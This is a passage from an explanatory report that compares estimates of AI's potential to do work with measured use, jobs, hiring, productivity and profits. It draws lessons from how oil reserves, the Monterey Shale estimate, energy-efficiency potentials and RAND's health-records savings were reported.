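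By contrast, the half weight for assistance makes observed exposure understate how much people use Claude. Computing's score of 33% means that people used Claude for tasks filling somewhere between 33% of working time, if all the use was automated, and 66%, if it was all assistance. The 2023 ratings give full credit to any task that a chatbot alone can speed up, even if a person still does it. An occupation whose workers used Claude's help for every task would therefore score 100% on the 2023 ratings but only 50% on observed exposure. Part of the gap between 94% and 33% comes from this difference in scoring and would remain even with universal adoption.

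Massenkoff and McCrory compared both measures with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, while the 2023 ratings alone showed no relationship with it. This mildly supports the usage data, but the projections are also estimates, since most of that decade hasn't happened yet.

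### Unemployment and the hiring of young workers

The two economists then looked for effects on jobs in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. They compared the quarter of workers whose observed exposure was highest with the 30% who scored zero, before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Unemployment rose slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

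Their method could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point. As an example of a change the data would reveal, they described a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment among the most exposed workers doubles from 3% to 6%. They gave no probability for this scenario, but the headline of Angelo's Fortune article called it "absolutely possible", which made an illustration of the method's sensitivity read almost like a warning.

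The hiring results were less reassuring. Among people aged 22 to 25, the share starting a job in a highly exposed occupation each month fell by about half a percentage point, while the share starting one in an unexposed occupation stayed at about 2%. On average since ChatGPT's release, young people found exposed jobs at a rate 14% lower than in 2022. That fall was only just statistically significant, and workers over 25 had no such fall. Young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to college. Few of them would appear in the unemployment figures for exposed occupations, because many people looking for a first job have no previous occupation to report.

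The hiring chart originally had the labels for exposed and unexposed workers swapped, so readers who saw it in its first few days may have drawn the opposite conclusion. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected it on 8 March.

McCrory repeated the unemployment comparison in July with newer data and again found no relative worsening for exposed workers, though hiring of young people had weakened further. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, contrasts McCrory's finding with the warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. McCrory also gave a forecast,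 saying he doesn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by mid-2027.

### Objections to the study

The theoretical side of the comparison relies on judgments made in 2023, and The Decoder, a technology news site, warned that this estimate of AI's potential might itself be wrong. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the ratings could be updated. They also report that 97% of Claude use was for tasks rated feasible. This suggests that the raters missed few of the tasks people now use AI for, but it doesn't show that AI can do the tasks rated feasible that nobody uses it for.

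One company's customers are also a poor sample of the workforce. Claude is popular with programmers, and the study counts only traffic directly through Anthropic. Among people who answered the survey of Claude users in Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Brookings warns of a "streetlamp bias" in early research on AI and jobs, meaning that the research favours topics with good data.

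Anthropic also sells the product it is measuring, and a large gap between potential and use implies a large market still to win. The March study states that as AI improves and spreads, "the red area will grow to cover the blue", meaning that observed exposure will reach the theoretical level. This turns an upper bound into a forecast with no date, and nothing in the data supports it. The finding on unemployment is convenient for an AI company too, but it deserves more trust than that forecast because it contradicts the company's own chief executive and relies on public data that others can check.

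### Coverage since March 2026

Anthropic's June report gave no new figure to compare with the 33%, but it included a survey that asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were higher than observed exposure for the same occupations and lower than theoretical exposure. The users were judging a stricter condition than the 2023 raters, who judged only whether AI could halve the time, so the lower answers don't show that the 2023 ratings were too high. Nearly six in ten users expected the share to be larger in a year, which Anthropic can check by asking again in 2027.

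A simpler measure with a longer history is the share of jobs in which people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. Anthropic found that this share rose from 36% in data from January 2025 to 49% by November. According to Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026), it barely changed in February 2026. The measure is cumulative, so it can't fall, and the pause means that most of the new use went to tasks people were already doing with Claude. Three months is too short to show that use has reached a limit.

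Use within those tasks seems to have grown quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, average 20 hours a week with it. Observed exposure could easily miss this growth, because a programming task that was already covered adds nothing more when ten times as many people use Claude for it. *Learning curves* also found that the automated share of use fell sharply among businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Under the half-weight rule, this would lower observed exposure even if total use had grown.

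### Was the potential too high, or is adoption slow?

The gap may exist because the 2023 raters overestimated what AI could do, in which case use will level off well below the rated potential. Or AI may be able to do the work, but firms and workers are slow to use it because of laws, software that doesn't fit, or the need for a person to check the results. Use will then keep rising for years even if AI stops improving. Mouchel and colleagues add that low use in one company's records may only mean that people are using another product.

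The 2023 raters classed authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. Every explanation could apply to this task: the law may require a pharmacist or doctor to give the authorisation, the model may not be reliable enough, or pharmacies may already use other software.

Repeated measurements could separate the two main explanations.

| Measurement | If the potential was overstated | If adoption is slow |
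|---|---|---|
| Use for the same list of tasks, with the same weights, every year | Levels off far below the rated potential | Keeps rising |
| Trials of AI on tasks for which few people use it | Little time saved, or worse quality | Time halved at equal quality |
| Use at firms that adopted AI early and heavily | The same tasks remain without AI | Those tasks begin to use AI there first |
| Differences between people who do the same work | Shrink, because all of them meet the same limit | Large at first, then shrink as others catch up |

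The trials would need to include an old model as well as a current one. If a 2023 model can halve the time on a task that people only started using AI for in 2026, people were slow to adopt it. If only a 2026 model can, the raters were wrong about the models they had at the time, even though their rating has since become correct. Rising use alone doesn't show which happened, because the models and people's habits are changing together.

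The evidence so far differs by kind of work. In computing, slow adoption and the half-weight rule probably explain most of the gap. Anthropic is a useful case because it has few of the usual obstacles to using its own models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, and just reading everything the agents produced would take even non-technical staff half their week. But use on this scale would be hard to explain if AI could do little more computing work than the 33% figure implies.

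European data also suggest that adoption is slow. In *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), the share of workers using generative AI was 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of jobs and nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. The exposure scores therefore predict fairly well where people use AI, but more than three-quarters of workers in the most exposed jobs weren't using it. Some of them may have tried it and found it useless for their tasks, but a survey of use wouldn't show that.

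The 2023 estimate of potential looks too high for tasks that need special software, since the newer ratings by Mouchel and colleagues put far fewer tasks in that category. A planner who treats the whole gap between potential and use as future growth will overestimate adoption in jobs with many of these tasks, while one who treats today's use as the limit will underestimate adoption, most of all in computing.

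## Checking the estimate against productivity, profits and jobs

People can use AI for much of their work without any change in their employer's profits or headcount. In the letting office example, the gain from AI shrinks at each step from a single task to the national statistics.

| Level | What an analyst would measure | Result for the office |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Time for work done with AI | A third less |
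| Worker's week | All hours, with and without AI | 5 of 100 hours freed |
| Firm's accounts | Costs and income | Costs up by a $2,400 licence, income unchanged |
| National statistics | Output per hour worked | No change |

The freed time is worth $10,400 a year at $40 an hour, but the staff spend it on tenants' calls, which bring in no fees. If the better service later attracts more landlords, the gain will then appear in the accounts and the statistics.

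### Developers with and without AI

The best evidence on single tasks comes from trials that randomly assign whether people may use AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. That result is now out of date because it describes the tools of early 2025.

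METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and by 4% for the new ones. The margin of error ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both ranges include no change.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would otherwise take 20, so the average left out those savings of 90%.

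The refusals are some evidence that AI helps, though people may also like a tool that only makes work less tiring. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions its author deliberately skewed high.

Brookings reports that most other studies of teams and firms have found benefits, many of them in coding or customer service. In one exception, consultants did worse because they relied on AI for tasks beyond its abilities. The firms in these studies were early adopters, so other firms may not see the same gains.

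### What workers report about their week

A trial of single tasks can't show how a whole week changes, so researchers also ask workers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

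Estimates of speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A letting agent who had never made brochures might now make one for every flat, each in ten minutes instead of the two hours it would take without AI. That is a twelvefold speed-up on work the office had managed without. Speed therefore tends to overstate the benefit, and value is closer to what an employer cares about.

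Working three times as fast means spending two-thirds less time, which is far more than either group saved in the trial. The survey covered different people and slightly newer tools, but faulty memory and enthusiasm probably explain part of the gap. In the early-2025 trial, METR had both self-reports and measured times for the same developers, who overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. The 26 minutes a day that British civil servants reported saving may be too high for the same reasons.

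METR's staff, who know about that finding, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample may also be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again. That would show whether their reports rise as they expected, but not whether the gains are real.

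Time saved on tasks doesn't always shorten the working week, either. Brookings cites research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that exposure to AI increased working hours and reduced employees' satisfaction.

### Why profits move less than workers' productivity

McKinsey's latest survey of companies, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar gap among the 1,719 people who responded in May and June. Of those who used AI in their jobs, 80% said it had improved their own productivity, but only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as in 2025, while the share whose organisations were rolling AI out widely rose from 38% to 44%.

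The 37% could stay flat even if the gains grew, because a company whose gain from AI rose from 0.1% to 4% of profit would count the same in both years. But larger gains don't seem to have become much more common. The share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant is also unchanged, at about 6%.

Some of the workers' gains go into tasks that bring in no money, as in the letting office. Others go to customers, if competitors cut their prices too. AI also costs money to run, and a fifth of respondents said their organisations had limited its use for that reason. Savings do appear in departments such as supply chains and customer service, but they are mostly 10% or less and can be too small to notice in a whole company's accounts.

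These answers are also opinions, mainly from executives and senior managers, who can't observe what profit would have been without AI. The companies with the largest reported gains were twice as likely as others to have a set process for measuring them, so some of the other companies may have gains they haven't noticed. Brookings warns that executives also have a reason to overstate AI's effects, because blaming AI for layoffs sounds better than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic.

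The survey also shows how far off executives' expectations can be. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. They also overestimated workforce growth, with 13% expecting AI to add staff and 8% reporting that it did. Now 39% expect a reduction over the next year. If they are wrong by the same proportion, about 17% will report one. The share may well be higher, because AI agents can do more than they could a year ago.

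### Output per hour in the United States

National productivity statistics have the opposite problem, because they combine AI's effects with those of everything else that affects productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported that US output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. The bureau's revised release of 8 December, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), raised this to 2.4%.

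To estimate AI's contribution, an analyst has to guess how fast productivity would have grown without AI. If the baseline is the average growth between late 2007 and late 2019, 1.5% a year, that leaves 0.9 points for AI and other new causes. If it is the average since 1947, 2.2%, that leaves 0.2 points. The first result is within the range of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year that most of the estimates discussed earlier imply, and the second is below it. Both baselines are reasonable, so the same statistic can seem to support a large effect or almost none.

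The statistics are also too noisy to show a modest effect quickly. Quartz (2026) reports that productivity growth for the first quarter of 2026 was revised from an annual rate of 0.8% to 0.3%. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (Times of Oman, 2026) gives the first estimate for the third quarter, which the December release raised to 4.9%. That revision alone moved the yearly rate by 0.3 points.

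Revisions can also reach back much further. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters of 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised its estimates of productivity growth for those years.

The self-reported time savings from November 2024 implied a productivity gain of 1.1% across the workforce, two years after ChatGPT appeared. If that was right, AI had been adding about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which data revisions and ordinary swings in growth could easily hide.

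Comparing industries helps less than it might seem to. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year, so the growth came from elsewhere, perhaps from offices, where AI is more common. But manufacturing had also lagged between 2007 and 2019, when its productivity grew only 0.1% a year. Output per hour also rises whenever firms sell as much with fewer people, whatever the reason. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) describes finance, information and business services as growing while losing jobs, and attributes this to streamlining and corrections to pandemic hiring as well as automation.

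### The argument that gains come late

Brookings expects any lasting effect of current AI to take years to appear in data on employment, output or productivity. The effects of earlier technologies took years or decades to appear because businesses first had to change how they worked. Spending on AI can therefore rise long before measured gains do.

Measured productivity can even fall at first. Suppose the letting office pays only for the hours it needs, and AI reduces these from 100 to 95 a week. For the first year, staff also spend 6 hours a week cleaning up records and writing instructions for the software. The office then pays for 101 hours a week and lets the same number of flats, so its output per hour falls by about 1%. When the preparation ends, output per hour rises by about 6%, although the software hasn't improved.

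McKinsey's survey offers some support for this argument. Nearly three-quarters of the companies with the largest gains had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. ITPro reports that the consultancy Accenture also found that changes to companies' processes lag behind their use of AI. But both consultancies sell this kind of redesign, and successful companies may have more money to spend on it.

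A lag is plausible, but people can also use it to explain away any disappointing result. The explanation is useful only with a prediction, such as that firms which reorganised in 2025 will have higher output per hour by 2028 than similar firms that didn't. The unchanged 6% in McKinsey's survey is slight evidence against a short lag. The history of earlier technologies doesn't establish how long the lag will be, because a firm can subscribe to AI in an afternoon but may take as long as ever to reorganise its people.

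### Three studies of jobs

Interpreting employment data also requires knowing what would have happened without AI. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares employment in 38 occupations with very high scores for how well AI can help with their activities and 35 with very low scores. The scores are based on 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4% in the high-scoring group and shrank slightly in the low-scoring group.

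The comparison is very different if it starts in 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The figure for the high-scoring group since 2022 is approximate because it comes from the paper's rounded growth rates.

| Occupations | Change 2019–2024 | Change 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 with the highest AI scores | +4.1% | +1% to 2% |
| 35 with the lowest AI scores | −1.3% | +5.7% |

The low-scoring occupations lost 9.5% of their jobs in the first year of the pandemic, compared with 4.2% for the high-scoring ones, and were still recovering after 2022. The paper reports raw totals without adjusting for such differences, so neither column isolates the effect of AI. It also leaves out every occupation between the extremes, and its data end before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026. It does show that employment in high-scoring occupations hadn't generally collapsed by 2024.

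Broady and colleagues also sorted 70 of these occupations by Frey and Osborne's risk scores. Average employment fell by 3% in the high-risk group and by 6% in the medium-risk group. The high-risk group included fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131%, and without them its average would also have fallen by about 6%.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, studied jobs and pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for the investment company Apollo, using Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. They found no detectable effect on employment in highly exposed occupations, but real wages there were about 6.7% lower than the trend in other occupations would suggest. They describe this as slower wage growth, but they analysed wage levels, so 6.7% is the total gap after ChatGPT's release, not an annual loss.

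Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are taking AI's gains through lower pay instead of job cuts. They may be right, but the pay gap could also come from unusually large raises in jobs that AI barely affects. Broady and colleagues found that average pay in their low-scoring occupations rose by 13% in 2023 alone, and suggested that labour shortages in manual and service work might be one reason. Apollo's most dramatic figure, a 24.3% wage gap for service workers, comes from a small group of occupations, and Edlich and Slok themselves advise caution.

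Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe the third study, a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. It finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

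The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Brookings cites work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, which fits interest rates better than AI. The report also found that the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries with widespread AI use, but hardly changed in the wider economy. That points more directly to AI, but the average includes the boom years, so industries that sought unusually many beginners then would show a larger fall even if AI had no effect.

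Hiring can slow while the unemployment rate stays steady. Brookings describes payroll data showing that young workers' employment fell more in occupations exposed to AI, and a household survey showing that unemployment rose less for exposed workers. Anthropic's economists also found weaker hiring of young people without a clear rise in unemployment. A reader who checks only the unemployment rate would miss much of the evidence that AI affects jobs.

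### Why the platform can change the answer

Apollo's result also depends on whose AI use it counts. Yin and Ogut used 13.1 million survey records on American workers from 2015 to 2024 to test how much this matters. They compared how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations, and repeated the comparison with ten exposure measures, keeping the workers, years and statistical method the same.

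All ten comparisons showed lower employment where exposure was higher, but the size of the difference varied. With the earliest data from Claude's consumer version, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points. With the latest data, the fall was 0.22 points.

The estimated effect on employment changed sign when Anthropic's measure of observed exposure was rebuilt with data from different groups of Claude users. Data from consumer conversations gave a statistically significant fall in employment, while data from businesses that connect Claude to their own software gave a rise that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The business data therefore don't show that AI creates jobs, but a researcher who had only those data would not have reported a loss.

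The likely reason is that the two versions have different users. Computing occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of business ones, but only 3.4% of US employment. The business data therefore make computing look even more exposed relative to other work, so the estimated effect of AI depends heavily on how programmers fared, whether or not AI was the cause.

Yin and Ogut also adjusted the measures to match the mix of occupations in the workforce. This shrank the estimated job loss for observed exposure by 93%, to a level indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for Copilot fell by 42% but remained statistically significant. The most exposed occupations also changed, from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

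Programmers appear often in Claude's records partly because they use AI more than cashiers do, and the adjustment removes some of that real difference along with the bias. Weighting also can't account for a clerk who stops appearing in the records after losing a job to AI, so usage records are better evidence about people AI helps than about people it replaces. A finding about jobs deserves more trust if it holds across several platforms, with and without such an adjustment.

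### What a finding of no effect can show

A study that finds no effect may have been too imprecise to detect one. Apollo estimated that employment fell by about 6%, with a margin of error running from a 21% fall to an 11% rise. "No detectable effect" is an accurate description of this result, but the result is also compatible with the loss of a fifth of the jobs in highly exposed occupations.

Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, found the same weakness in European data. They compared employment growth with an index of how fast AI-skilled hiring grows relative to all hiring. A typical increase in the index was associated with employment growth about half a percentage point lower. But most of the evidence came from two or three countries, and by one calculation the comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 2.1 percentage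 points or more. The index also rises when other hiring falls, even if firms hire no more AI specialists, so it can't show displacement by itself.

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and it determines how much a null result should change an analyst's beliefs. Suppose an analyst thinks AI is equally likely to have cut employment in exposed occupations by 10% or to have had no effect. With Apollo's margin of error, a real 10% cut would produce a statistically significant result only about 23% of the time, so a null result should lower the analyst's probability of a cut from 50% to about 45%. If the study could detect such a cut 80% of the time, a null result should lower that probability to 17%.

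Even a study with high statistical power can't refute an upper-bound estimate that has no date, such as McKinsey's 57%. A null result is evidence about the other factors in the multiplication, such as how many firms have adopted AI and how much time it saves them. If AI is already widely used and such a study still finds no effect, at least one of those factors must be smaller than expected, or employers must be using the freed time for other work.

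The same data can rule out claims that give a date and a size. A claim that AI would halve employment in highly exposed occupations by 2025 is far outside Apollo's margin of error. In the earlier worked example, AI saves 3.4% of hours over ten years, which adds about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, roughly the size of December's revision. Someone who expected that much in 2024 should have expected no clear effect in the national statistics by now.

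## How other fields report what is possible and what is expected

Other fields had to deal with estimates of what is possible long before AI did, and some wrote rules to keep those estimates separate from forecasts. The rules for oil are the oldest and strictest, and people have worked hard to get around them.

### Classes and grades of oil

Oil engineers have standardised their definitions since the 1930s. The current international version is the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018). It separates the chance that a company will develop a deposit from the amount of oil the deposit would then yield. The chance of development determines the deposit's class. The right-hand column of this table adds a rough equivalent for AI.

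| Term | Meaning | Rough equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Oil that a company expects to recover from a known deposit through a commercial project | Hours that a funded project should save |
| Contingent resources | Oil in a known deposit that isn't commercial yet, for example because there is no market | Hours that software could do but at too high a cost |
| Prospective resources | Oil that might be recoverable from deposits nobody has found | Hours that would need software nobody has built |
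| Technically recoverable resources | All the oil that current technology could produce, regardless of cost | Technical potential |

For prospective resources, engineers multiply the chance of finding the oil by the chance of developing it. If these are 30% and 50%, the chance of commercial production is 15%.

Within each class, engineers give a low, a best and a high estimate. Suppose the estimates for an oil field are 40, 60 and 100 million barrels. There should be at least a 90% chance that the field yields 40 million barrels or more, a 50% chance that it yields 60 million or more, and a 10% chance that it yields 100 million or more. If the field qualifies as reserves, the first 40 million barrels are "proved", the next 20 million "probable" and the last 40 million "possible". So "possible" has a fixed meaning here, unlike in the battery experiments.

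The Society of Petroleum Engineers also forbids companies from justifying a project by its high estimate alone. Anyone who adds reserves to the other classes must also report the amount in each class. If a company no longer reasonably expects to go ahead with a project, it must move the oil from reserves back to contingent resources.

### What oil companies may tell investors

US securities law is stricter still. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 229.1202 (Item 1202) Disclosure of reserves* requires oil companies to report their proved reserves each year and allows them to add probable and possible ones. With narrow exceptions, it bars all other resource estimates from public filings. Staff guidance from the SEC (2013) says companies may not combine the three grades into one total. To count undrilled oil as proved, a company must have made a final investment decision and must normally drill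 within five years.

These rules kept the larger numbers out of the filings, but companies gave them to investors in presentations. In autumn 2014, Energy Voice published Bloomberg data on 73 US shale drillers, of which 62 gave the public a higher figure than in their filings. On average, the public figure for "resource potential" was 6.6 times the proved reserves. Rice Energy reported 100 million barrels to the SEC but told investors it had 2.7 billion. Some of the public figures included wells that would lose money and projects with less than a 10% chance of success.

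Scott Sheffield, who ran the driller Pioneer, told Bloomberg that shareholders understood the difference because institutions owned 95% of the company. That may be true, but Sheffield also gave senators the larger figures to persuade them to lift a ban on crude oil exports.

The oil industry reasonably objected to the official number because some fields take longer than five years to develop. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade group, made this point in *Energy Reserves and Resources* (2014), a reply to Bloomberg. It cited government figures of 29 billion barrels of proved reserves in the United States at the start of 2012, and another 209 billion that were unproved but technically recoverable. Over the next ten years the country pumped more than 29 billion barrels, so proved reserves would have been far too low as a forecast of all future output.

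The best estimate, proved plus probable, is closest to a forecast, but only three companies reported anything beyond proved reserves to the SEC. Most investors therefore had a deliberately cautious number and a very generous one, but no official figure for what engineers expected.

Enforcement has also been uneven. BloombergQuint's *Culture of Inflating Oil Reserves Helped Stoke U.S. Shale Boom* reports that the SEC fined Shell $120 million over its reserves in 2004, but that high-profile penalties stopped after the current rules took effect. Two engineers said executives had told them outright to inflate reserves. The head of one reserves-evaluation firm said clients had fired it for being too conservative. The reliability of a required 90% probability depends on the person who estimates it, who often works for the company or wants its business again.

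### The Monterey Shale

The rules for companies don't apply to governments, universities or newspapers. The Monterey Shale, a rock formation in California, is the best-known example of what can happen without those rules.

In 2011, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, published an estimate by the engineering firm INTEK in its *Review of Emerging Resources* that the formation held 15.4 billion barrels of technically recoverable oil. INTEK reached that figure by assuming 16 wells on each of about 1,750 square miles, or about 28,000 wells, with each well producing 550,000 barrels.

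The agency warned that output can vary tenfold between wells in the same formation, that nobody had tested how long shale wells would keep producing, and that the estimates would change. It didn't mention any plan to drill 28,000 wells.

The University of Southern California's *The Monterey Shale & California's Economic Future* (2013), which an oil trade group partly funded, then estimated how many jobs the oil could create. The researchers called the 15 billion barrels "reserves", a class that requires a commercial project. They used the growth rates of North Dakota and other shale states to project how California might respond to a similar boom. In their middle scenario, the state would have 512,000 extra jobs in 2015 and 2,815,800 in 2020, 10% above the baseline for that year.

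They called the study preliminary, wrote that "precise forecasts are not really feasible" and admitted that the results might be "very optimistic". But they also reported the number of jobs to the nearest hundred, which made the estimate look more precise than they said it was.

A rough check would have raised doubts even before anyone revised the oil estimate. The study gives the extra personal income for every fifth year from 2015 to 2030, and filling in the years between with straight lines gives a total of about $2.6 trillion. At $100 a barrel, close to the price at the time, all 15.4 billion barrels would have been worth about $1.5 trillion. Oil workers' spending creates income for other people too, so the total could exceed the value of the oil. But the projection could have held only if companies had pumped nearly all the oil by 2030 and almost every dollar had stayed in California.

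In April 2014, Quast (2014) told a U.S. House subcommittee that the Monterey Shale might hold 15 billion barrels of oil and be the largest such "reserve" in the world. The next month, the EIA cut its estimate from 13.7 billion barrels to 600 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. officials cut estimate of recoverable Monterey Shale oil by 96%* (2014). The newspaper gives 13.7 billion as the 2011 estimate, but the agency's 2011 review gives 15.4 billion. The cut rounds to 96% from either number.

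INTEK had assumed that the Monterey would yield its oil as easily as shale elsewhere. The productive shale in North Dakota and Texas lies in fairly even layers, but earthquakes have folded and shattered the Monterey. Wells that used the new drilling methods there didn't produce much.

The EIA had also published a forecast, but hardly anyone quoted it. Scientific American's *Friday Factoid* reports that the agency had expected the Monterey to produce 14,000 barrels a day between 2010 and 2040, or about 150 million barrels over thirty years. That is 1% of the 13.7 billion-barrel potential. When the agency cut the potential by 96%, it raised the forecast to 57,000 barrels a day, or about 620 million barrels in total. The forecast could rise while the potential fell because they measured different things, and job projections should have been based on the forecast.

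Later estimates were lower still. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2015) put the shale oil in the deepest part of the San Joaquin Basin, the main area in question, at 21 million barrels, with a 95% chance of at least 3 million and a 5% chance of at least 53 million. Tennyson, Charpentier and colleagues (2016) estimated another 13 million barrels for the Los Angeles Basin in *Assessment of undiscovered continuous oil and gas resources in the Monterey Formation*. These assessments leave out oil that has moved from the shale into shallower rock, where the survey thought companies might eventually add about 3 billion barrels to the reserves of existing fields.

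### Three potentials for saving energy

Energy planners usually publish estimates of what is possible and what is expected together. ACEEE, a US research group that promotes energy efficiency, distinguishes technical, economic and achievable potential. The first two mean much the same as they do for AI, and achievable potential is the part that programmes could realistically get people to adopt. EPRI's *U.S. Energy Efficiency Potential Through 2040*, from the electricity industry's research institute, starts with technical and economic potential and discounts them to estimate achievable potential.

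Steven Nadel and two colleagues at ACEEE compared 11 such studies in 2004. The table gives the median savings as a share of energy use.

| | Technical | Economic | Achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 40% | 22% | 9% |
| Electricity | 33% | 20% | 24% |

It helps to print all three potentials. A minister who sees 40% next to 9% for gas, for example, is unlikely to budget for 40%. For electricity, the median achievable share is higher than the median economic share. That would be impossible within one study, but not every study reported all three potentials, so the medians come from different groups of studies.

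This system seems to work better than the oil rules, probably because of how people use the numbers. ACEEE notes that potential studies help to set savings goals and funding for efficiency programmes. A utility that accepted a goal based on technical potential would fail publicly within a few years, so it has a strong reason to insist on the achievable figure. The Ontario Energy Board's *2024 Natural Gas Achievable Potential Study Final Report* (2024) has "achievable" in its title.

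The achievable figure still isn't a full forecast, because it usually has no probability attached and depends on how much a programme spends. The definitions also vary between studies, although the national *Guide for Conducting Energy Efficiency Potential Studies* (Mosenthal and Loiter, 2007) set out common methods.

### RAND's $81 billion for health records

Health economists were not required to publish an achievable figure. In 2005 Richard Hillestad and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, estimated in the journal Health Affairs that electronic medical records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. About $77 billion would come from greater efficiency, assuming 90% of hospitals and doctors adopted the systems, and the rest from safer care. The researchers said that "potential" assumed widespread adoption, effective use and changes in how health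 care worked, and that they weren't predicting what would happen. Cerner, General Electric and other companies that sold health technology helped pay for the work.

Barack Obama's 2008 campaign cited the $77 billion in its health plan. In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered hospitals and doctors about $27 billion to adopt electronic records. Supporters also made other arguments for the law, such as fewer medical errors, so its passage can't be attributed to the estimate alone.

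The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, had objected in May 2008 that RAND measured the potential effect of health IT instead of the likely effect, which would account for obstacles to using it well. The CBO also objected that RAND had based its savings estimate on studies with favourable results and left out those that found none. The second objection is more serious because it means $81 billion could have been too high even as an upper bound.

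In 2013 Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones, also of RAND, reviewed what had happened since the estimate. They found mixed evidence on efficiency and safety, and noted that yearly health spending had grown by $800 billion. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and couldn't exchange records, and providers that hadn't reorganised their work. Spending might have grown even faster without the technology, so its growth doesn't refute the estimate. The problems they blamed are more telling, because they are failures to meet the conditions that the 2005 team had listed. By 2015 more than 80% of hospitals had at least a basic system, but there was still no obvious saving of $81 billion.

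The CBO declined to treat a potential saving as an expected one, and the UK Treasury later did the same with the £45 billion. An official forecaster protects a budget from relying on potential savings, but politicians can still quote the larger number.

### "Up to" in advertising

Advertising law makes sellers prove the maximum. When the FTC released the window-advert experiment in 2012, it said that advertisers who use "up to" should be able to show that consumers are likely to get the maximum result "under normal circumstances". A vendor that offers letting offices software to save "up to 60 hours a week" would therefore need evidence that offices normally save about 60 hours, and a single office's result wouldn't be enough.

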